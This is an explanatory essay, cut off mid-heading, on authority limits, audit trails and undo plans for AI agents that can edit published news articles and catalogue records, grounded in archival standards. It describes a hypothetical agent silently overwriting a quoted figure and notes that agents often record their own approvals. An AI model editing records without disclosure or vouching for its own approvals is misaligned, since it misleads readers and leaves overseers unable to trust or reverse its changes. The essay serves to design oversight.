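# Authority limits and audit trails for AI agents that can edit published records

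## Records, archives and software that can change them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling other programs, known as tools, that search, calculate, send messages or change stored content. Some agents can now edit published records, which are publicly available works and documents that other people may cite or rely on, such as news articles, videos and library catalogue entries. The two most important safeguards for such edits are authority limits and audit trails. An authority limit is a rule, enforced by software outside the agent, about which changes the agent may make to which objects and with whose approval. An audit trail is a chronological log from which someone else can reconstruct who changed what, when, and on whose authority. Both safeguards are older than AI, but an editor that is itself a program and chooses its own edits is new.

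### What makes a document a record

Archivists use the word "record" more narrowly than most people do. The entry *record* in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, an international research project on digital records, defines it as a document made or received in the course of a practical activity and then set aside for action or reference. An invoice is a record of a sale because the seller wrote it as part of the sale and then kept it. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary defines a record more loosely, as information on some medium that people use to extend their memory or to support accountability. Under both definitions, a document's value as evidence comes from its connection to something that happened. If someone rewrites the invoice a year later, it is no longer good evidence of that sale, even if the new wording is more accurate.

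An archive takes in records from the person or body whose activity produced them (archivists call this the record creator) and preserves them for the long term. Much useful material never reaches an archive. The American federal definition of government records, which both glossaries quote, excludes stocks of publications and library material that an agency keeps solely for reference. A newspaper in an agency's library is therefore not one of that agency's records, but the same issue in its publisher's files is a record in the archivists' sense, because the publisher produced it in the course of its own work.

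People rely on news articles, videos and catalogue entries as evidence. A news article shows that a newspaper published certain words on a certain date, and is weaker evidence that those words are true. A video of a speech can show what the speaker said and in what tone. A catalogue entry shows what a library held and how its staff described it. Readers also use the entry to find the item, so a wrong date or a missing line can hide a book that is still on its shelf. Archives may hold copies of these records, but a link normally leads to the publisher's live copy, which the publisher can change at any time.

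Most readers do not verify records. The archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo, quoted by InterPARES Trust, compares records to taxis and alarm clocks because we use all of them without checking, even though we know that some are fraudulent or unreliable. This is sensible as long as tampering is rare or leaves marks.

Software was altering records before AI agents existed. Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last* describes how official business now happens in e-mail, chat apps and cloud documents. In 2024, the permanent holdings of the US National Archives grew by 463 terabytes of digital material. Because file formats go out of use, archivists regularly convert old files into current formats and keep a careful log of what they did. A careless conversion can misrepresent the original, as appears to have happened to e-mails connected with the financier Jeffrey Epstein,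 which the US Justice Department released with rendering errors. A file converter applies one rule to every file, and an archivist who suspects a fault can run it again and compare the results. An agent, however, decides what to change case by case and may decide differently the next time.

### How an agent gains write access

A language model on its own only produces output, and other software must turn that output into a change on a web page. This software gives the agent write access, the technical ability to create, change, move or delete stored content. The most prominent standard for connecting models to such software is the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released openly. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* named content repositories among the systems that the protocol would connect to AI assistants. It has since spread very widely. The maintainers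 of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits when they announced the current version in July.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how a model calls a tool. Suppose an editor asks an assistant to fix a date in an old newspaper article. The application the editor is using, which the protocol calls the client, requests a list of tools from a server, a program that provides access to the newspaper's website. The list gives each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model receives the list with the editor's request, selects a tool for updating articles, and fills in the article's number and the new text. The client sends the call to the server, which changes the article and returns a result. The model uses the result to decide whether to make another call.

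The specification describes tools as "model-controlled". The editor asked for a date to be corrected, but didn't name a tool and didn't see the replacement text unless the client displayed it. The call also passes through the client and the server, and either can refuse it. Authority limits belong in those two programs, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions depends on the model following it.

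Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the client makes requests on behalf of a "resource owner", using an access token, a digital pass that a separate authorization server issues. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that this owner is the human user whose calendar, code or bank account is at stake. So an agent typically works with that user's rights. If an editor's account can rewrite every article since 2009, the editor's agent can too, unless the token or the server limits what it may do.

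The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026) reported in March that the hosting service WordPress.com had added 19 operations that let agents create, change and delete posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. Its MCP connection had previously been read-only. An agent has the same role on the site as its user, so with an Editor's account it can edit posts but not site settings, and with a Contributor's account it can write drafts but not publish them. For self-hosted WordPress sites, WordPress's *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) introduced an adapter that turns site functions into tools an agent can find and run. WordPress runs more than 43% of all websites, according to figures The Next Web cites from a December 2025 event held by Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com.

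### Capability, permission and traceability

Whether an agent can make a change, whether it is allowed to, and whether anyone can later tell that it did are separate questions. People confuse them, partly because programmers use "permissions" to mean the settings that make an action technically possible.

An agent's capabilities depend on its tools and credentials. It can update posts if the server offers a tool for updating them and the agent's token is valid.

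For records, permission depends on whether the people responsible have authorised the particular change. A newspaper may have a policy that nobody alters a published quotation without the managing editor's consent, but an editor's account can still make the change, and so can an agent using that account. The policy becomes an authority limit only when the client or the server blocks the edit until the managing editor approves it.

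Traceability depends on what records remain after an agent acts and who can see them. Jetpack, a plugin that links WordPress sites to Automattic's services, gives the people who run a site a log of agents' tool calls, showing each action and its time. This log is somewhat useful to a newspaper that uses Jetpack, but not to its readers, who cannot access the site's administration area. If an agent uses an editor's account, a log that lists only the account name does not show whether the editor or the agent made a change.

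The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification says that servers "must" have proper access controls, which in technical standards marks a requirement. It uses "should", which marks a recommendation, when it says that a person should always be able to deny a tool call and that clients should log tool use for audit. A developer can therefore comply fully with the protocol and still build an agent that edits without asking and leaves no log on the client's side. When the WordPress connection launched in March, the agent described each change and waited for confirmation, according to The Next Web. Site owners can now choose between an agent that asks before every change and one that proceeds on its own, according to Anthropic's listing for the connector.

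Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list authorization, delegation from a user to an agent, and logging as separate areas of work in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also ask industry how an agent could log its actions in a tamper-proof way and how to tie each action back to a human approval, but they leave both questions open.

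Waghmare and Sufi (2026) point out in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to call a tool does not establish that anyone can reverse a mistake made with it. On WordPress.com, the same agent can delete a post, a category or a tag with the same kind of call. The post's owner can recover it from the trash for 30 days, but a deleted category or tag is permanently lost.

### Version history, backups and hashes

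Three ordinary techniques do most of the work of detecting and reversing changes.

Version history is the series of earlier versions that publishing software keeps alongside the current one. WordPress stores a revision for each saved draft or published update, highlights added and removed words, and has a button for restoring an old version. Local settings determine how much of this history is kept. On UNC School of Medicine sites, pages have revisions but posts, events and profiles do not. Wake Forest University found that unlimited revisions were clogging its database and capped them at fifteen per page. That is enough for a person who revises a page occasionally, but an agent that saved twenty small changes in an afternoon would push out every version from before its edits.

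A backup is a separate copy of a file or a whole site as it stood at one moment. It helps most when whoever can change the original cannot reach the copy. For this reason, the National Research Council's *Record Integrity and Authenticity* (2005), which advised the US National Archives on its electronic collections, recommended keeping several copies in different places under different administrators. If nobody notices an error before the next round of copying, the backup will contain it too. Waghmare and Sufi also note that restoring a saved file can erase work that a colleague did after the agent's edit.

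A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. The same contents always give the same string, and any change, however small, will almost certainly give a different one. With the common algorithm SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba5fb0a30e and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db32271fe25. Someone who computed a document's hash last year can compute it again today to check whether the document has changed, without reading it. This is the usual test of fixity, the property of not having changed since an earlier check.

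A hash does not show what changed in a document or how important the change was, and it cannot restore the old text. Anyone who can alter both the document and its stored hash can make them match, so the National Research Council advised keeping hashes apart from the records and suggested printing them in a newspaper's classified advertisements. It also described an error that no hash would catch, in which a clerk clicks "Revert" just before "Save as" and saves a second copy of report 492 under the name "agency report 493". If the archive hashes the file after that mistake, every later check will pass even though the file contains the wrong report.

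### A silent edit and a visible correction

Suppose a local paper reports in March that the council's finance director said a new swimming pool would cost £4.2 million. A resident quotes the article in a formal complaint. In June the final bill comes to £3.8 million, and the editor asks an agent to update the paper's older articles. The agent checks the March figure against the latest report and changes it to £3.8 million.

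The article now gives the correct cost of the pool, but it misreports what the finance director said in March. The resident who accurately copied the original sentence now looks careless or dishonest. Nobody meant to deceive anyone, and a fact-checker who looked only at the number would approve the edit.

A visible correction would have left the March sentence alone and added a dated note below it with the final cost. Archivists call this an annotation, meaning an addition to a finished record that leaves the original content unchanged. If the paper had misprinted the director's figure, it could have changed the text and added a note giving the earlier wording. In both cases, a reader in July could tell what the article said in March and when it changed, and the resident's quotation would still make sense.

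After the silent edit, recovering the old sentence depends on luck. The editor may find it in the version history, if the site keeps one and its cap on stored versions has not removed it. The resident may have a printout, or a web archive such as the Wayback Machine may have stored a copy in time. A hash of the article's text from March would show only that the text had changed. Restoring the old sentence repairs the page but does not reach the people who read the altered version, so Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly restorable only if no outsider has seen it or acted on it.

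Researchers can run controlled experiments to test how often agents make edits like this one and how well limits, logs and undo work against them. They can check the results against platforms that already use machine editors, reported incidents and measurements of web pages over time. An altered page's remaining value as proof depends on archivists' standards and the law of evidence.

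## What archival standards require before a record is trusted

### Diplomatics and the people behind a record

In medieval Europe, monasteries and towns proved their rights with charters, many of which were forgeries. Diplomatics, the study of the form, structure and context of individual documents, grew out of efforts to tell genuine charters from false ones. Its practitioners ask who issued a document, who worded it, whom it addressed, when it was issued, and what business it was part of. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti (2010) argues that these questions are general enough to apply across centuries and legal systems, and that they have also helped identify electronic records.

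Researchers at the University of British Columbia worked with the US Department of Defense on trustworthy electronic records between 1994 and 1997 (Duranti, 2001). InterPARES, which later continued as InterPARES Trust, began in 1999. MacNeil (2004), in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry*, examines how both projects used diplomatics as their method. InterPARES's Authenticity Task Force studied live electronic systems. *Providing Grounds for Trust II* describes how the task force used the results to draw up requirements, which it published in 2002.

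In diplomatics, several persons take part in making a record. InterPARES's *Principles and Criteria* requires at least an author, a writer and an addressee, and Duranti (2010) adds an originator and a creator. Suppose a solicitor words a resident's complaint to the council about the swimming pool, the resident signs it, and her son e-mails it from his account. The resident is the author because the complaint goes out in her name. The solicitor is the writer, and the son is the originator. The council is the addressee, and it is also the creator because it received and filed the complaint.

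Archivists also distinguish a record's authenticity from its reliability. MacNeil (2011), in *Trust and professional identity*, traces this distinction to historians and scholars of evidence. Reliability is a record's truth as a statement of facts, and it depends on how close the observer and the recorder were to those facts. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and has not been tampered with or corrupted. The newspaper's March article about the pool was authentic even though its figure was too high. The silent edit in June corrected the figure but made the article inauthentic.

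### Why integrity does not mean identical bits

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) divides authenticity into identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from every other record, such as the names of the people involved, its dates, its subject and its attachments. Another of these attributes is the archival bond, the record's link to other records of the same activity, often expressed as a file number.

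A record has integrity if nothing essential to it is missing or corrupted. InterPARES considers an electronic record to meet this standard if the message it is meant to communicate is unaltered, even if the stored bits are different. An authentic copy of an e-mail can be plain text, as long as it shows the author, addressee, receivers, date and content. A map must keep its colours and layout, but an archive may store it in any of several file formats.

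A file's hash changes when an archive converts a map to another format, and also when someone replaces £4.2 million with £3.8 million in an article. So a person has to decide whether the record's message has changed, and the answer depends on what the record was for.

InterPARES distinguishes records that still exist exactly as their creator first made them from records that have changed in some way, and it places virtually all electronic records in the second group. Saving a file moves it from display to storage, opening it moves it back, and something can go wrong at each step. Sending the file to another system or updating the software adds risk.

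Archivists accept a changed record as authentic because its creator continues to rely on it in regular business. For electronic records, which people can alter by accident or on purpose, InterPARES also asks for evidence of how the creator has kept them.

### Presumption and the eight benchmark requirements

A presumption of authenticity is an inference from known facts about how someone made and kept a record. The preserver can draw it without examining each record in detail. InterPARES lists the relevant facts in eight benchmark requirements for the record creator. There is no pass mark, but the presumption is stronger the more requirements the creator meets and the more fully it meets them.

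| Requirement | What the preserver needs evidence of |
|---|---|
| A.1 Record attributes | Every record has an inextricable link to explicit facts about its identity (persons, matter, dates, archival bond, attachments) and its integrity (office handling the matter, office responsible for the official copy, annotations, technical modifications) |
| A.2 Access privileges | The record creator has defined and enforces who may create, modify, annotate, relocate and destroy records |
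| A.3 Loss and corruption | The record creator has working procedures to prevent, discover and correct both |
| A.4 Media and technology | The record creator has working procedures that protect records as storage media decay and technology changes |
| A.5 Documentary forms | The record creator has settled what form the records of each procedure take |
| A.6 Authentication | If the law or the organisation needs formal authentication, rules state which records need it, who performs it and how |
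| A.7 Authoritative record | If several copies exist, procedures identify the authoritative one |
| A.8 Transfer of documentation | When records leave the live system, procedures determine which documentation must go with them |

The task force found little consistency in how live systems stored the attributes in A.1, and in many cases the systems did not capture the archival bond at all. Losing an attribute can make a record false even when its text is intact. Suppose an office e-mails a notice to everyone on "List A" and later changes the list. If it archives the notice with the new list, the notice will appear to have gone to people who never received it. The office has to preserve the original list with the notice.

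Requirement A.2 covers "access privileges concerning the creation, modification, annotation, relocation, and destruction of records". The record creator can assign these rights separately, so a person allowed to annotate a record need not be allowed to rewrite it. The creator should assign them by competence, which in archival theory means the authority and capacity to carry out an act.

The record creator must then give the competent person the exclusive ability to perform the act, usually through a table of user profiles. It must also keep an audit trail of everything each officer does to each record, except viewing. A newspaper that requires a password for its editing system but lets every editor rewrite every article doesn't meet A.2 unless every editor has authority over every article.

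The commentary on A.3 pairs backups with a log of the additions and changes made since the last backup. With both, staff should be able to "rebuild forward from any back-up copy". Suppose a newspaper backs up its site on Sunday night and the database fails on Thursday. Staff would restore Sunday's copy and then reapply the changes logged since then.

Staff can rebuild an article from the log only if the log contains the changes themselves. An entry such as "article 5127 updated, Tuesday 14:02" is useful to someone checking who did what, but nobody can rebuild the article from it. If that update turned out to be a bad edit, staff with a full log could also rebuild the site as it stood at 14:01 and reapply the later changes, although they would have to check any that built on the bad edit.

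Under A.7, the authoritative record is the copy that the record creator considers official. It is "usually subject to procedural controls that are not required for other copies". A news article may appear on the newspaper's website, in print, in an app and on partner sites. If the newspaper has not decided which copy is official, a reader who finds a difference between two copies cannot tell whether it is an error or a correction. InterPARES allows several authoritative copies for different purposes. A newspaper could treat the print edition as authoritative for what it published that day and the website as authoritative for the corrected text.

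Authentication, the subject of A.6, is a declaration by an authorized person or body that a record is authentic at a particular moment. It doesn't keep the record authentic afterwards, so InterPARES accepts digital signatures as support for such a declaration but considers them insufficient to establish a record's identity and integrity over the long term.

If the presumption of authenticity is weak, the preserver can try to verify authenticity by examining the records and other reliable information about them. InterPARES suggests methods that include comparing records with copies held elsewhere or on backup tapes, checking registers of incoming and outgoing records, analysing the text, studying audit trails and taking testimony from a trusted third party. For the pool article, that could mean comparing the live page with the resident's printout. This work is slow, and if an organisation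 keeps poor logs, everyone who later needs to rely on its records has to do it.

### What a preserver must do before attesting to a copy

Once records pass to an archive, the preserver must meet all three InterPARES baseline requirements before it can attest that its copies are authentic.

B.1 requires adequate controls over how the preserver transfers, maintains and reproduces records. Custody must be unbroken, someone must monitor the security procedures, and reproduction must not change the content or any required annotations and elements of form. B.2 requires documentation of each reproduction. B.3 requires the archival description, the archive's account of the records for its users, to include the changes the records have undergone since their creation.

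These requirements concern copies because, in the words of the InterPARES principles, "no original survives" in an electronic environment. An archive can preserve only the ability to reproduce a record. InterPARES distinguishes three types of copy:

- A copy in the form of the original is identical to it, although someone made it later.
- An imitative copy reproduces the content and form, but a reader can always tell it from the original.
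- A simple copy reproduces only the content.

For a web page, rough equivalents would be a complete duplicate of its files, a screenshot, and the text pasted into an e-mail. A copy of any of these types is authentic if the official preserver attests to it, and the attestation stands until someone disproves it. Plain text from a trusted archive can therefore be better evidence than a copy that looks perfect but has an unknown origin.

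The documentation under B.2 starts with "the date of the records' reproduction and the name of the responsible person". It also covers how the copies relate to the records the archive received, and how copying affected their form, content, accessibility and use. If the preserver knows that a copy does not fully reproduce the elements that express a record's identity and integrity, it must document this and make the information readily accessible to users, so a log that only a website's administrators can see would not be enough.

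The preserver must also be a trusted custodian, which for InterPARES means showing that it has no reason to alter the records or to let others alter them. A publisher can't easily show this for its own live website, because it has many reasons to change old articles, including good ones such as fixing errors and responding to legal complaints. Under InterPARES's principles, a system could protect the records it holds by tracking every action, giving users only copies, and blocking changes by unauthorised persons. Those controls stop working when a record leaves the system, and they are at risk whenever someone modifies the system itself.

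### What ISO 15489, OAIS and PREMIS add

InterPARES describes the evidence a preserver needs. Three widely used standards deal more directly with daily records management and the data an archive stores.

The 2016 edition of ISO 15489-1, the international standard for records management, lists four qualities that records should have: authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. Its guidance on integrity is more specific about annotations than the InterPARES requirements. An organisation should specify which additions people may make to a finished record, in what circumstances, and who may authorise them. Every authorised addition, annotation or deletion should be identifiable and traceable. A newspaper could also follow this rule for its corrections.

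The Open Archival Information System, or OAIS, is a reference model for organisations that preserve information over the long term. Space agencies developed it, and its latest revision became ISO 14721:2025. An archive that follows the model stores the content along with identifiers, context, provenance (the history of the content's origin and custody), fixity information such as hashes, and access rights.

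OAIS also distinguishes a new version of archived material, produced by a migration meant to preserve it, from a new edition, produced by changes meant to improve it. Converting an old article to a current file format would create a version, while updating the cost of the pool would create an edition. Calling the update "maintenance" would hide that difference.

PREMIS, which the Library of Congress maintains, provides fields for recording what happened to a digital object. Its data dictionary reached version 3.0 in 2015. An archive records an identifier, a type, and a date and time for each event, such as a format conversion or a fixity check, and can add details and an outcome. It links the event to the objects affected and to the "agents" involved. An agent in PREMIS is any person, organisation or piece of software that takes part in an event, a broader meaning than AI developers give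 the word.

### The objection that authenticity is a social construction

The InterPARES requirements treat authenticity as something a preserver can assess and then maintain. MacNeil and Mak (2007), in *Constructions of Authenticity*, argue that authenticity is a social construction, which people in different fields and periods have built for different purposes. Heather MacNeil also wrote about diplomatics as InterPARES's method.

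MacNeil and Mak's clearest example is Michelangelo's *Last Judgment* in the Sistine Chapel. Church authorities objected to its nude figures, and in 1565 and 1566 painters covered twenty-three of them with loincloths. Later painters brought the total to forty-one. During the restoration that ended in 1994, conservators removed most of the loincloths known to date from after 1750 but kept the sixteenth-century ones as historical documents of the Counter-Reformation. The restored fresco therefore differs from both what Michelangelo painted and what visitors saw in 1900. MacNeil and Mak conclude that conservators construct a work's authenticity according to their ideas about what matters in it.

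Courts in common-law countries tend to trust business records partly because employees make them routinely and can be reprimanded or dismissed for inaccuracy. This reasoning assumes a bureaucracy with a clear hierarchy and close supervision, and may not apply to organisations that work differently. Duncan's *Authenticity or Bust* treats social construction as the most tangible form of authenticity. The archival scholar Eric Ketelaar uses "archivalterity" for the acts of change that transform the meaning and authenticity of a body of records as people pass it on.

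If these scholars are right, meeting all eleven InterPARES requirements cannot settle whether a record is authentic for every user. InterPARES already accepts part of this, since its test of integrity depends on the record's purpose. But the argument doesn't support silent editing. MacNeil and Mak want archivists and librarians to disclose their decisions so that users can judge whether the material meets their needs. Readers can't judge a change to a quotation if they don't know about it. MacNeil and Mak also accept that a business record may have its effect only if its text remains fixed.

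In a survey of historians of Canada, 71% said that they always or often question the reliability of archival sources, but only 18% said the same about authenticity. Even professional users of archives seem to rely largely on the institution to detect tampering.

### Pages that change by design

InterPARES counts something as a record only if it has a fixed documentary form and stable content. Many web pages have neither. A live blog grows all day, and a newspaper's home page may change every few minutes. MacNeil and Mak observe that no final act closes a digital work the way publication closes a printed book. The InterPARES definition, applied strictly, would exclude much of what people cite online.

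One solution is to treat each state of the page as a separate document. The home page as it stood at 10:00 on 4 March has fixed content, even though the page at that address can change. This helps readers only if someone keeps the earlier state and the person citing it says which state they mean.

Duranti offers another answer, called bounded variability. A document can vary and still be stable enough if fixed rules control the changes, so that the same query always produces the same result. A library catalogue can meet this test even though it displays a different list for each search, because repeating a search on the same data returns the same list. An agent that rewrites the catalogue entries does not meet it, because the agent changes the data and may word the next entry differently even when given the same instruction.

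### Whether AI requires new archival concepts

Yeo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice*, expects AI to change archivists' daily work far more than their ideas. He considers deepfakes to be forgeries in the traditional sense. They are easier to make and harder to detect than older forgeries, but they don't require a new concept of authenticity.

Yeo also quotes the records manager James Lappin, who separates low-stakes uses of AI, such as ranking search results, from high-stakes ones, such as changing how long an organisation keeps a record or who may see it. Lappin argues that people may be unable to undo the harm from high-stakes uses, because an expunged record is gone and revoking access may come too late. Overwriting an article without keeping the old text is high-stakes for the same reason.

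In *Positioning paradata*, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh (2023) disagree with Yeo's view of the concepts. They argue that AI brings an unfamiliar nonhuman agency into archives and that archivists need new concepts and vocabulary to document it. They propose keeping paradata, which is information about the procedures and tools used to create or process a record and about the people who carried out those procedures. For an edit to a news article, this could include the model, its instructions and the tools it called. In *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) add that archivists must learn to analyse AI systems before they can identify which of this information to preserve.

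Yeo's argument is convincing for forgeries, because a forged letter and a deepfake are false in the same way. It is less convincing for an agent that makes authorised edits, because diplomatics assigns every role in making a record to a physical or juridical person. *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* defines a juridical person as a collection or succession of physical persons, such as an organisation, a committee or a position. A newspaper and the post of managing editor both fit this definition, but an AI agent is neither a juridical person nor a physical one, because it is neither a collection of human beings nor a human being itself.

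*Neither physical nor juridical persons* (Mordell, 2021) discusses this problem in terms of electronic personhood, the idea that a machine might have a status of its own. Yeo cites the article for the suggestion that AI may lead archivists to rethink what records and archives are, but he doubts that AI will require a fundamental reinvention of archival ideas.

Requirement A.1 calls for the writer's name, and InterPARES defines the writer as the person with the "authority and capacity to articulate the content of the record". This definition is hard to apply if an editor asks an agent to update an article and never sees the new wording. The editor had the authority, but the agent, which had none of its own, articulated the content. Neither fits the definition well, and naming only the editor would hide how the text was written.

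An archive can keep an accurate log without deciding whether software is a person. ISO 15489 allows software to count as an agent if it routinely performs records processes, and PREMIS lets an archive link several agents to one event and give each a role. The entry for the pool edit could name the editor as "authorizer" and the AI system as "executing program".

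## From archival requirements to rules for an agent

The InterPARES requirements supply the five acts that a record creator must control, the principle that rights follow competence, the attributes a log should hold, and the duty to recover lost or corrupted records. They contain no rules for software that chooses its own edits, so the other steps are inferences: that an agent has no competence of its own, that its targets fall into four kinds, and that each act on each kind deserves a particular default. An archivist could accept all eleven requirements and still disagree with some of these inferences.

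An invented case shows how the rules would work. A regional newspaper scans its website and finds 40,000 articles that contain a broken link or some version of a long-serving councillor's name. Her name is Elisabeth Marsh, but she also appears as Elizabeth, Liz and, in articles from before her marriage, Elisabeth Cole. Ruth Adler, the paper's archive editor, asks an agent to repair the links and standardise the name.

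### Borrowed competence

Competence consists of authority and capacity. Adler's agent has the capacity, since it could rewrite all 40,000 articles overnight with a valid token, but it has no authority because the newspaper has not appointed it to any post and cannot hold it accountable for a bad edit.

Organisations already let software pay invoices and delete expired files unprompted, and ISO 15489 lets such software count as an agent. But a person with authority adopted the policy the software applies, and that person or a successor can withdraw it.

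PROV, a standard data model for recording where data came from, describes delegation in much the same way. Open Provenance's *ActedOnBehalfOf*, a software interface for the model, states that whoever delegates a task "retains some responsibility for the outcome". LinkML's *Class*, a reference page for the same concept, gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but the model doesn't specify who bears the responsibility or to what degree. If a newspaper logged only such a chain, everyone in it could blame someone else for a bad edit.

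So one named person should lend the agent authority for a stated task, and that person must already have the authority. Adler can lend the right to add notes to old articles. If only the managing editor may approve changes to quotations, Adler can't lend that right, even if her account lets her make them.

The agent also needs its own account. If it used Adler's, she would lose the exclusive ability that InterPARES requires, and the log would not show which edits were hers and which were the agent's.

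Adler's permission could cover the public copies of the 40,000 articles and the paper's name index. It would let the agent read them, prepare proposals as drafts, and add notes and index entries that she has approved, but not change article text, headlines or bylines. The permission would expire after 14 days, or sooner if Adler left her post, and the server would enforce every part of it.

### Five acts on four kinds of object

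InterPARES describes a draft as a temporary compilation made for correction, so outsiders have no reason to rely on it yet. A content creator's published work carries someone's name, and readers may already cite it. The other two kinds are an institution's authoritative record and its archival descriptions or access copies. An access copy is a duplicate that users consult in place of the preserved file.

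In the table below, "allowed" means the agent may act within a task that a named person has assigned. "Approval" means a person with authority must accept the specific change, or an exact list of changes, before it takes effect. "Forbidden" means the server gives the agent no way to take the action.

| Act | Draft | Content creator's published work | Institution's authoritative record | Archival description or access copy |
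|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Allowed: a person reviews it before anyone relies on it | Approval: publication puts words in someone's name | Forbidden: the publishing system files what a person has approved | Allowed as a labelled draft: an archivist decides whether to release it |
| Modification | Allowed, if the system keeps earlier versions | Forbidden in place: overwriting removes the evidence of what readers saw | Forbidden: there is no better copy to check it against | Approval, as a new version: users may have relied on the old one |
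| Annotation | Allowed: a comment leaves the draft intact | Approval: readers will attribute the note to the publisher or author | Approval, as a separate linked file: the record stays untouched | Approval: a wrong label can hide an item or tie it to the wrong person |
| Relocation | Allowed: no outside citation depends on its address | Approval, with a redirect: citations depend on the address | Forbidden: a move can break custody and the archival bond | Approval: users need the link between description and item |
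| Destruction | Approval: it may be somebody's only copy | Forbidden: people who cited it would lose their evidence | Forbidden: a person must apply the retention rules | Approval for an access copy that the archive can remake; forbidden for a description |

When an object belongs in two columns, the stricter default should apply. For example, the web version of a news article can be both a reporter's published work and the newspaper's authoritative record.

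The defaults for destruction are strict because nobody can correct a mistake. ISO (2016) defines destruction as eliminating or deleting a record irreversibly. Descriptions get more protection than access copies because InterPARES considers the description the primary source of information about an electronic record's history once only copies of the record exist. An archive can make another access copy from the preserved file, but it may have no other account of what happened to that file.

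### Notes and new versions instead of overwriting

A dead link is still evidence of which document the reporter relied on, and a working replacement may lead to a version the council has since revised. InterPARES counts an attachment as an integral part of a record even if it is a physically separate, linked file. A hyperlink to another organisation's website is a looser connection, but a reader who follows it also needs to know which document the reporter meant. Adler's agent should therefore leave the old link in place and add a dated note with the new one.

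The name needs a different kind of addition. Librarians have long grouped variant names under one standard heading without changing the wording of the title pages. The newspaper can do the same with an index entry for Elisabeth Marsh that leads to every article about her, whatever name the article uses. A find-and-replace would treat "Elizabeth," "Liz" and "Elisabeth Cole" all as errors. "Elizabeth" was a misprint, but "Liz" may be what a colleague called her in a quotation, and "Elisabeth Cole" was correct at the time.

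Some changes need new wording, for example when an article gives the wrong dose of a medicine. The ban in the table covers only replacing published text in place, so the agent can draft a new version for a person to approve. The website would then display the new version and keep the old one available behind a dated correction notice.

The authoritative record needs stronger controls than other copies, so the agent should have no write access to it. The newspaper could store each version in a separate system as it is published, and build its public pages from those stored versions plus approved notes. If the agent damaged a public page, staff could rebuild it. Many small publishers have only one database, so their live page is also their official copy. Before the agent makes its first edit, they would need to export a copy to storage that it cannot reach.

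### The minimum log entry

The minimum fields come mainly from the integrity attributes in A.1.b and the preserver's documentation in B.2. One integrity attribute, technical modifications, includes any change in how a file encodes its content.

Requirement B.2 concerns copies in an archive, so applying it to an agent's edits is an inference. The reason for the requirement still holds, because in both cases a later user sees something other than the first version and needs to know how it came about. The table shows one complete entry from Adler's project, for a 2014 article that links to a council report on flood defences.

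| Field | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Object and act | A.2 | Article 18204, public copy; annotation |
| Date and time | B.2.a | 2 December 2026, 14:02 UTC |
| Responsible person | B.2.a | Ruth Adler, archive editor |
| Handling office | A.1.b | Digital archive desk |
| Office holding the authoritative record | A.1.b | Managing editor's office |
| Agent and instruction | Inference | Link agent, own account, model build of 18 November; "repair broken links" |
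| Approval | Inference | Adler approved the list containing this note on 1 December; the publishing system recorded it |
| Type of annotation | A.1.b | Link note |
| Technical modification | A.1.b | None |
| Relation to other copies | B.2.b | Public copy of version 1; authoritative version 1 unchanged |
| Content before and after | A.3 | Before: no note. After: "The council has moved this report", with the new link |
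| Effect | B.2.c | Article text unchanged; readers can open the report again |
| Known shortfall | B.2.d | No 2014 copy of the report survives for comparison; the note tells readers this |
| Reason | Inference | The old address returns an error |
| Undo | A.3 | Withdraw note 18204-1; no other change depends on it |

Engineers working on agents have arrived at similar lists. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for networks of agents, sets minimum fields for recording changes to shared vocabularies, which resemble the name index. The fields include the operator, the time, the old and new values, the reason, the scope of the impact, the basis for rolling the change back and the status of index rebuilding. Adler would need that last field too, because a corrected entry does not help readers until the site's search uses it.

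*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats an audit record that names only the acting party as insufficient for agents. It also makes each entry permanent, so staff correct a mistaken entry by adding a later one that refers to it. Archivists follow the same rule when they annotate records.

The approval field is only as reliable as the system that fills it in. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), agents often record their own approvals, which gives an auditor no independent evidence that a person agreed. In Adler's project, the publishing system fills in the field when she signs in and accepts the list. Keeping anyone from rewriting the log afterwards is a separate problem that requires tamper-evident storage.

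Not everyone should see the whole entry. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes different views for different people. Someone affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the remedy. Marsh could then learn why an article appears under her name and how to object. Readers need the note and its known shortfall on the page itself, in keeping with B.2.d.

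### The undo plan

A.3 sets out a duty to correct loss and corruption. Its commentary is mostly about system failures, but an agent that attaches the wrong report to an article also corrupts the public copy. If this duty covers agents' mistakes, a newspaper should not let an agent make a change until the newspaper knows how to reverse it.

Adler's plan has five steps:

1. Before the run, staff copy the public pages and the name index to storage that the agent cannot reach. InterPARES expects recovery to include the indexes needed to find records, as well as the records.
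2. The agent adds notes to one batch of 500 articles. Staff withdraw them all and compare the pages with the copies.
3. If the test works, the agent continues in batches of 500. The server stops the run if a batch produces errors or if Adler presses a stop button.
4. To reverse a batch, staff withdraw its notes one by one, using the log. They restore whole pages from the copies only as a last resort, to protect colleagues' later work.
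5. Each withdrawal gets its own log entry, and the newspaper tells any partner site that has already received the affected pages.

The server might also crash halfway through a batch. The A.3 commentary distinguishes complete updates, which must appear in the rebuilt files, from incomplete operations, so the log must record when the agent started and finished each article. The newspaper must also exempt the project from any cap on stored versions.

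### Whose consent counts

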